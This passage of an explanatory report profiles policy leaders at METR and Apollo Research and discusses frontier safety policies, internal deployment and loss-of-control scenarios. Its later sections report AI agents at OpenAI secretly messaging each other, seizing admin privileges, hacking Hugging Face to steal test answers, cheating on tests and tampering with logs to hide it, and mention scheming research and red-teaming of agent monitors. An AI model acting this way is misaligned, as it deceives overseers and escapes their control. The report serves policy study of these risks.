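# Policy and governance leaders at independent AI evaluation organisations

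## Who leads policy work at the independent evaluators

Third-party evaluators are organisations, separate from AI developers and governments, that test frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) or assess how developers manage the risks of building them. Two of the best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit in California, and Apollo Research, a company that started in the United Kingdom and opened a San Francisco office in 2026. METR's president, Chris Painter, once worked at the US Defense Department, and Apollo's chief governance officer, Charlotte Stix, once worked at the European Commission. Both now work on what companies and governments should do about the evaluators' findings.

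### The two organisations

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of AI researcher Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page. The team announced in September 2023 that it would separate from the center, and it took the name METR that December, according to METR's *Updates* page. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page.

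METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps with little supervision. At first, METR measured what agents could do, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether an agent might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

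In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and it reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later in the year a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR also carried out an industry-wide study, for which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them.

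Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which an AI system knowingly deceives people to pursue goals they did not intend. The timeline on its *About Apollo* page starts in 2023. In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's public release and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme "in context", meaning in response to the goals and circumstances of a given task. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025.

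The two organisations fund this work differently. METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Developers do give it free use of their models in the form of tokens, the units of text they charge customers for, and METR calls the quantity significant. METR is managed separately from government but receives some government money. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance on assessing loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct,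 limit or stop an AI system.

Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project, until January 2026. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It also created a separate product arm, which now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour.

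To protect its mission from its investors, Apollo reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He held one of three seats at the time of the announcement, which mentions no veto, so the protection seems to depend a good deal on the other two directors. Philanthropy still funds part of the governance work.

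It is harder to establish whether developers pay Apollo for its evaluations. The announcement mentions "market demand" for them, and Foresight Institute's *Chris Akin* profile describes Apollo's chief operating officer as running a commercial side whose output leading AI companies and government safety institutes rely on. This makes fees likely, but neither source mentions a fee or a paying developer. Apollo's product arm gives priority to customers "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", so some of the companies Apollo evaluates could also become buyers of its software, which bears on how independent it can be.

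### What policy staff add to the testing

An outside evaluator cannot compel a company to open its systems, so someone has to agree with the developer which models the evaluator may examine, which records it may read, and what it may publish. METR's policy biographies accordingly describe dealings with companies as well as governments. In July 2026, METR published its view of the access outsiders would need to investigate an AI agent that had acted against human intent. Apollo's governance staff also study levels of access, as well as safe harbours, which are legal protections for researchers who probe a system in good faith.

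The other half of the job is helping officials decide what to require of a company once its model has been tested. Much of METR's work on this has been commenting on draft rules. It sent five submissions to US government bodies between June 2023 and March 2025. One, on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, asked for more on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability during a test. A model that underperforms in testing looks safer than it is. The last, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), suggested priorities for the White House's AI Action Plan and drew on METR's experience of testing models such as GPT-4.5 with their developers.

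The governance team has a broader programme, which Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* sets out in five parts. Two concern loss of control and the use of AI systems inside the companies that build them. A third is about how tests for dangerous capabilities can serve legislation, and a fourth consists of briefings and demonstrations for decision-makers.

The remaining part, on government purchasing, shows how a technical finding becomes a policy proposal. Apollo's researchers had found that models can scheme. The governance team put this in terms that defence buyers already use, arguing that a model that may covertly pursue its own objectives is not reliable enough, however capable it is. American defence and intelligence agencies already test what they buy and have flexible contracting powers, so the team recommended that they add tests for scheming, and for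 whether people can keep a model under control, to their existing procedures. The team believes this needs no new layer of bureaucracy.

The team has taken such proposals to many officials and agencies, including the European AI Office, the British, Korean and French AI institutes, officers from several US intelligence agencies, and Senate and House staff. The list shows who was willing to listen, but it is weaker evidence of influence because Apollo compiled it and does not trace any rule to a particular meeting. Apollo does say that its work on evaluations has informed legislation on both sides of the Atlantic.

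### Chris Painter and METR's policy team

Painter worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology before becoming a Technology and National Security Fellow at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Defense Department's office for bringing AI into military use. He was METR's policy director in February 2025 and its president by April 2026. According to METR's *Chris Painter* page, he leads the organisation's engagement with governments and AI companies, works to expand its third-party risk assessment, and has helped shape the safety policies that developers publish. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Chris Painter* page.

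The exact date of Painter's promotion is unclear, but it falls in the fourteen months between the two descriptions of him. METR's list of updates has no entry for his appointment, though METR did announce an earlier change in the same position, when Emma Abele moved from president to executive director in April 2024.

METR also has no obvious successor to Painter as policy director. Jasmine Dhaliwal, a former British diplomat who worked on missile defence and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, leads METR's communications and its dealings with the federal government, according to METR's *Jasmine Dhaliwal* page. Rox Heston, whose background is in US policy on emerging technology, works with Barnes on strategy, according to METR's *Rox Heston* page. Jide Alaga came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and as of 2025 worked on risk management policies for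 national security threats, according to METR's *Jide Alaga* page. All three have the title of policy staff. Painter probably kept the policy brief when he became president, since his biography still lists him as responsible for relations with governments and companies.

His public role grew during 2026. In August he discussed AI agents that had "gone rogue" on the technology podcast Hard Fork, according to CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules* (2026). On 30 September he testified before a Senate homeland security subcommittee. The hearing followed an AI agent incident that METR had investigated, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that with concern about AI rising, policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems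 do. This is a fairly modest view of an evaluator's role in politics, and it matches METR's stated mission of discovering and publishing evidence.

### Charlotte Stix and Apollo's governance team

Stix has degrees in philosophy, fashion design and the performing arts, and founded a culture magazine before moving into policy. She oversaw projects worth €18 million at the European Commission's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Unit and contributed to the EU's AI strategy, according to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge. She then joined the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where she studied how technologists and policymakers could work together and what regulation might achieve.

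She later worked with the Commission again, as coordinator of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of outside advisers. By 2021 she was also writing a doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology on the ethics, policy and regulation of AI, according to the *Charlotte Stix* page from a conference held that year by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society. She did this work before joining an organisation that tests AI models.

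Her first known title at Apollo was head of AI governance, which the World Economic Forum's *Charlotte S* profile still gives. Apollo now lists her as chief governance officer and part of its leadership, with Akin and the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. She also co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large multi-author survey of AI risks, according to the publication list of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

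Apollo divides its public work differently from METR. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) page shows that METR's witness at the September hearing was Painter, who leads its policy engagement, while Apollo's was Hobbhahn.

Two of Stix's colleagues also have policy records. Matteo Pistillo is a lawyer qualified in New York and the EU who began working on AI security at Stanford, according to Lawfare's *Matteo Pistillo* page. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* page summarises his research, which includes an early report on the risks of AI systems inside companies and a proposal for weighing the benefits of frontier AI against its risks. The research also covers "precursory" components, the smaller abilities that a model acquires on the way to a dangerous one, and how developers could disclose them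 securely before release.

Before joining Apollo, Alejandro Ortega studied physics and philosophy at Bristol and did freelance research on nuclear power regulation and voluntary safety standards, according to *Alejandro Ortega* (2025), a page from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. Apollo has since proposed a system for tracking AI incidents that threaten national security, which borrows from incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety.

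### Counterparts in other organisations

Michael Chen used to work on policy at METR, according to its *Michael Chen* page. He advised leading developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, helped review one developer's report on sabotage by AI agents, and contributed to a catalogue of cases in which agents had exceeded their operators' intent. He is now AI science advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where his subjects include critical safety incidents and the risks from AI that developers use internally, according to the *Michael Chen* profile from MATS, an AI safety research programme. California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to that office, which explains why it would want someone with experience cataloguing them.

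Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes the auditing of AI companies. AVERI focuses on the system under which outsiders would check developers, whereas METR and Apollo also do the checking. Henry Papadatos, executive director of SaferAI, is also interested in the rules. He told the Axios reporter Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies' current openness is good but insufficient because it depends only on their goodwill.

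The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do some of the same testing of frontier models, and METR and Apollo work with such government bodies regularly. But the institutes answer to ministers or agency heads, and a change of government can change their priorities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its executive director, Meserole, also gives evidence to Congress, and presented *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) to a House cybersecurity subcommittee in June 2026. A legislator could easily hear from Meserole and Painter on overlapping subjects in the same year without noticing that Meserole represents developers and Painter represents an organisation that assesses them.

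Commercial contractors are harder to classify. Booz Allen, a defence and technology firm, evaluates AI systems for clients and is separate from the developers. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. In September 2026, firms of this kind could compete to become the recognised evaluator, partly because some White House officials and AI executives thought the established safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies.

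## Safety policies that tie safeguards to capabilities

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model turns out to have a stated capability. METR did much to develop the idea, and its policy team advises companies on how to apply it. Developers publish these commitments in frontier safety policies. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy.

### The parts of a commitment

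A commitment starts with a threat, a specific way a model could contribute to severe harm. For example, a capable enough model could coach someone without the necessary expertise through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the commitment takes effect. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic's threshold for this threat in late 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

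The developer also needs a test that would detect this ability. One option is an uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well people carry out steps of the task with and without the model's help.

If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how customers use it. Neither of these stops a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. The thief can run the model privately and train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore tied the same threshold to a security standard that required it to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers covered included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did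 not cover states that design a new attack specifically to steal the weights.

Finally, the developer has to decide what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. Without a fallback, a company could cross its own threshold, find its security inadequate and carry on. Anthropic allowed itself interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it promised to delete the weights. It also promised not to train equally or more capable models until it met the security standard.

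### From METR's proposal to twelve company policies

METR suggested, on an early version of its website, voluntary safety standards for models able to replicate themselves without human help. On 26 September 2023 the organisation, then called ARC Evals, published a fuller proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic (2023) had put the first version of its own policy into effect a week earlier.

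METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

- the observations that would make further scaling unsafe;
- the protections needed to contain the risk;
- the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- the developer's response if a model passed the limits, including whether it was prepared to pause;
- the means by which outsiders could check that the developer kept its word.

METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. It also saw them as practice for regulation, because companies could try tests and safeguards faster than a legislature could write them into law. But it warned that the science of such tests was very new, and that evaluators might not catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

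At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no safety framework. IBM and Samsung had published related documents.

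METR compared the twelve policies and found nine common elements, though not every policy has all nine.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
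| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 |

Companies agree most readily on the elements that constrain them least. Every company has a process for changing its policy, but only eight state conditions for halting development, even by METR's generous count. Google DeepMind is among the eight, although it lets development continue if it judges its security adequate for other reasons, such as matching the security of comparable models.

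The wording on weight security varies just as much. Meta promised protection at its highest risk level only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold, using a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It recommended the fourth level for models that could fully automate its own AI research, but added that the whole field would have to adopt that level.

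### Painter's argument for conditional red lines

Painter (2025) argued in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that a test for a dangerous capability should lead to a decision. He thought one good use was to trigger information security requirements. A company should name the abilities it isn't yet ready to handle and treat them as conditional red lines. If its models reach one before the safeguards are ready, it stops advancing their capabilities.

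His second premise was that people can agree on red lines while disagreeing about how fast AI will improve. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far away, or imaginary, has little reason to object to them, because if they are right, no model will trigger the safeguards. This seems right about the safeguards themselves but is less convincing about the cost of preparing for them, since a company has to pay for tests and security planning before it knows whether it will need the safeguards.

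Painter then argued that red lines change how a company plans. Its leaders tend to see the teams that improve models as the source of new products, and safety and security as nice to have. Once they have written down which safeguards each capability will require, they can see that security might delay a future model, so they hire security staff earlier. Painter said he had seen companies do this. He was well placed to know, but he also advised the companies on these policies, and he gave no figures.

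Small companies may struggle to meet the security requirements. Painter mentioned startups that had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person had told him that meeting the requirements might mean halting research and moving the entire team onto security.

Money may not buy enough security for the most dangerous capabilities. RAND's third security level is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and its fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Painter noted that people disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state, or for how long. Yet the automation of AI research, the capability that had come to worry him most, might call for security against states. He argued that if AI systems can improve themselves, a developer can no longer set an upper limit on what they will be able to do,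 so it can't confidently rule out biological, cyber or other threats.

Developers were also running out of tests that their models would fail. In early 2025 a developer's usual argument for safety was that its model lacked a dangerous ability because it failed the relevant tasks. METR had spent months building AI research tasks that took human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected arguments of this kind to get steadily harder to make. He suggested that thresholds for automated research might instead rely on how much a company used AI internally, or on incident reports. Companies would also have to show that they could control a model that had the dangerous ability. He worried that they would move too slowly and keep making half-hearted arguments that their models were incapable.

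Painter also considered that a developer might reach a red line, find that rivals already had models just as dangerous, and conclude that stopping would do no good. METR's 2023 proposal would let the developer continue in this case if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Painter thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to break their red lines because others had. He wanted a company in this position to press for state intervention and show officials that the danger was real and immediate.

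Someone from the British government asked what sort of intervention would be realistic. Painter mentioned legislation or emergency action but did not recommend a particular measure. He thought the public and governments should reach their own answer, which could be stricter than anything the companies had volunteered. This makes the plan weakest at the most dangerous point, because it then depends on a government acting quickly on a problem that companies have just said they can't solve alone. Painter replied that governments would at least have rules to start from, since the companies would already have written down the limits they wanted everyone to follow.

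### What METR asked of governments

METR's requests to the US government became more ambitious over the same period. None of its submissions named an individual author, so they are not evidence of Painter's personal views, even though he led the policy team.

The first, in June 2023, answered a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Two more, in 2024, addressed draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. In June METR commented on how NIST's framework for managing AI risk should apply to generative AI, and in September it asked for more guidance on making safeguards robust and on elicitation.

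The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in 2024 that would require quarterly reports from developers planning to train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and from owners of very large computing clusters, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. In October, METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the plan and asked for small improvements. METR wanted the bureau to encrypt the reports it received, and wanted companies that had tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, software exploits or self-replication to hand over the results.

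The bureau's draft referred to measures that improve a model's "performance" on safety tests. In one of its corrections, METR proposed the word "safety" instead, because better performance on a test of how well a model helps to develop a biological weapon means the model is more dangerous.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and in its March reply METR made four main requests:

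- It wanted the government to help developers secure their models, since they might be unable to withstand hostile states alone. Officials could attack a company's defences as a foreign state would, share counterintelligence, or help build specially secured data centres.
- It wanted NIST to lead the writing of narrow formal standards for when and how developers measure critical capabilities.
- It wanted officials to prepare powers they might need later, including mandatory reporting, outside oversight of safety plans, and security requirements that rise with a model's capability.
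- It wanted the government to measure how far AI was automating research and development, for example by asking developers how much they spent on computing compared with staff.

In 2024 METR had mostly suggested improvements to documents that agencies had already drafted. By March 2025 it was proposing that the government take over parts of the if-then scheme, including the standards for tests and perhaps the safeguards, because, it said, developers "cannot coordinate to ensure that standards are created and followed on their own". METR was still cautious, asking officials to "prepare and consider" the new powers and saying that federal agencies already had the necessary mechanisms.

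### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

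Red lines were supposed to let optimists and pessimists wait for a test result instead of arguing about the future. A threshold that a forecast can trigger restarts that argument, because someone who expects progress to slow can reject the forecast.

There are still good reasons to allow forecasts. Strong security can take years to build, and a company that waits until its models have transformed its research may not have time to build it. OpenAI's policy also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" its most serious level. METR itself suggested in 2024 that the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask developers how much their employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year. There was also evidence besides Anthropic's forecast, since METR had estimated five days earlier that the company's models were already improving about twice as fast as before.

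Anthropic's decision also erred on the side of safety, by accepting that the threshold applied before current models had clearly crossed it. The greater worry is that a developer could use the same freedom to forecast that little will happen. Outsiders can repeat a test, but a prediction based on a company's private plans is much harder to check. It is also hard to tell whether safeguards are adequate for a model that does not exist yet.

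### Objections and the law

Critics have long complained that the thresholds are vague. Phrases such as "significantly help" and "dramatic acceleration" leave a company plenty of room to decide that its model falls just short. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed numerical levels of risk instead. In one version, a model would enter Anthropic's fourth safety level if its risk before safeguards exceeded one in 10,000 a year. Numerical thresholds would be clearer if anyone could measure such a risk reliably, but that seems doubtful for a new kind of catastrophe.

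A clear numerical threshold can still be lenient. xAI's policy allowed deployment if a model was dishonest in less than half of cases on a test that pressures it to lie.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the levels. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This covers much smaller disasters than the examples of catastrophe in Anthropic's first policy, which were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

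A second objection is that companies judge their own compliance and can rewrite the rules. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes the final decision on deployment and may accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when METR made its December 2025 comparison, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. Revision can be reasonable, since a policy from 2023 could not have anticipated the models of 2026, but a company may be most tempted to revise a threshold just as it is about to cross it.

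California now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Signatories to the EU code must keep a log of changes and give the European AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. These rules make it visible when a developer weakens its framework, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

METR never disputed the third objection, that voluntary promises are too weak, and itself called them insufficient in 2023. Some readers worried that its post would seem to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation, so METR edited the post to say that this was not its intent. Much of the scheme has since become law. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise may now violate the law. The framework must cover the security of model weights, the use of outside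 assessors, and how the company reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

The EU code goes further on when to stop. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. They agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The California provisions that METR compares with companies' promises to halt require only that a developer describe how it reviews the risks when deciding whether to deploy. Under the EU code, the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, and METR notes that there is no agreed definition of the word yet.

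## AI systems used inside companies and the risk of losing control

Many frontier safety policies focus on testing models before public release. In January 2025 METR argued that this ignores the period when only the developer has the model. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, and they may never release it. This internal deployment can endanger people outside the company, who may not know the model exists.

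### The danger before release

METR compared pre-release tests with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. They suit products whose main danger is to the customer, since no child chokes on a toy that is still in the factory. A powerful AI system can harm people who have never used it, and METR described three ways this could happen before release:

- Someone could steal the weights, or the methods behind them, and use the model to do harm.
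- Employees could misuse the model, or a few people could decide in secret how to use a very powerful system.
- AI agents could pursue goals that nobody intended. They might sabotage AI research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. This could begin during training.

METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were a better comparison, because society demands strong security for them long before anyone deploys anything. It also noted that training is harder to undo than release. Withdrawing a model from public or internal use ends the risks from that use, but the weights still exist and someone could steal them.

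METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security and internal monitoring, public rules for deciding when to scale up, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Internal use has since become more important. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of a May 2026 METR report, companies often use their most capable models internally for months before release. Agents work with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure for the next models, and they could exploit weaknesses in the monitoring. METR thought the agents of the time lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to take over.

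Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo also wrote about internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws on that paper, chiefly for the point that companies have strong economic and strategic reasons to use AI systems for AI research. In a winner-takes-all race, a company will also feel pressure to give its systems more freedom than is safe. The earlier paper is also one of the *Playbook*'s sources for recommending emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect.

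More openness about internal models could help the wrong people. METR accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that secrecy gives a model some protection. It therefore proposed limited transparency. Companies would publish how they make decisions, and would disclose dangerous capabilities much as security researchers disclose software flaws, after a delay if necessary. This seems reasonable, because a description of a company's decision-making would be of little use to someone trying to steal a model.

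Outsiders can't easily tell a responsible delay from a cover-up. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board. The public learned of this in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had kept the incident quiet for weeks.

The new requirements could also slow useful work. Testing models earlier takes staff time and computing power, and researchers may have to wait for a model that would help them. METR did not estimate the delay or the resources needed.

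### What counts as losing control

Stix and colleagues published the Playbook in November 2025 because officials were starting to write loss of control into law without agreeing on what it meant. The EU's code of practice defines it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent cheating on a test could count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not under the report's.

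The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. It plotted these on a graph with two axes:

- **Severity** is how many people an event affects, and how badly.
- **Persistence** is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. People may have to stop the AI system from taking further harmful actions, and also stop whatever process it has already set off. The authors compare this to halting a row of dominoes while it is falling, without standing the fallen ones back up.

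The team used cost as a stand-in for both, and converted it to a score:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

An event that costs $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The graph is divided into three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain, below a cost of about $1.4 billion | A coding system wiped a production database despite an instruction not to change anything |
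| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that is difficult, but possible, to contain | In a hypothetical scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events | Human extinction |

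Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. The $1.4 billion line, which scores 62, is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million.

The authors stress that their boundaries are inexact, but some of their choices can be disputed for other reasons. They gave each scenario the same cost estimate on both axes, so all 12 points lie on one diagonal line and the graph in effect has only one dimension. They justify this by saying that longer blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises tend to cost more. That is plausible for disasters already under way, but less so for an AI system that is very hard to remove and has not yet done much damage.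 The authors leave such cases to future research.

They also exclude Deviation from loss of control proper, partly because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the threshold. But the least costly scenario came to $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so the literature does not show where in that gap the threshold belongs. People who write AI scenarios also tend to write about catastrophes. Their better argument for the exclusion is that the EU code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the deletion of a single database does not have that impact.

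The method also leaves out disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future, because the authors considered it too uncertain to assess. Disempowerment is perhaps the clearest case of losing control in the ordinary sense.

### Limiting what a system can do

Researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI system would need to escape control, or how strong they would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend measures that do not depend on capability thresholds. They ask deployers to consider where a system is used, what it can access and what it is allowed to do.

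The same AI system can be fairly safe in one job and dangerous in another. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army carries less risk than one that helps to choose its targets. The authors count critical infrastructure, many military uses and AI research, including research inside AI developers, as high-stakes. They want people to check, for any deployment, whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

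A system's "affordances" are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Its permissions are the actions it may take with them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. The paper recommends giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and advises deployers to prepare for future systems that manipulate people into granting more.

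They expect these limits to weaken over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will have reasons to relax them, and more advanced systems may find ways around them. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

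The authors think it highly unlikely that society could stay in this state forever without losing control, and they call every deployment "a roll of the dice". The comparison holds if the risk of each deployment stays about the same. If each deployment independently carries a probability p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n deployments is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches certainty as n grows. If safeguards improve fast enough, p keeps falling and the total risk can stay low. The authors do not estimate any probabilities, so they do not establish which case is more likely.

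Their account of malfunctions also needs more detail. In their example, early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". This was strange but harmless. A disaster would require a much rarer kind of malfunction, and it is hard to know how rare.

The paper's practical advice holds up even if disaster is not close to inevitable. The paper recommends that society avoid the state of vulnerability if it can, and otherwise keep holding off the disaster with several layers of protection, including rules on acceptable deployments, emergency plans, rigorous testing, controls on what a system can affect, and monitoring by people and AI.

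### The Hugging Face incident

Eight months after the Playbook appeared, AI agents inside OpenAI got around restrictions of this kind. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, the agents had been communicating without the company's knowledge, and some had gained administrative privileges on internal systems. OpenAI found out when the agents' changes caused a service outage on 4 July 2026. It revoked the privileges, removed the agents' messaging platform and continued training the models. Within days the agents had built another message board. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

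Painter told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, puts the number launched at tens of thousands across several models, so Painter may have counted only some of them.

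Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs. He called the hack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious effort.

The incident is good evidence for METR's argument about internal deployment. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. A rule triggered by public release would not have covered a prototype. But the incident also complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because the agents escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. A developer needs to contain a model before finding out how dangerous it is. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers doubt better security controls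 alone will be enough.

### What the witnesses and senators wanted

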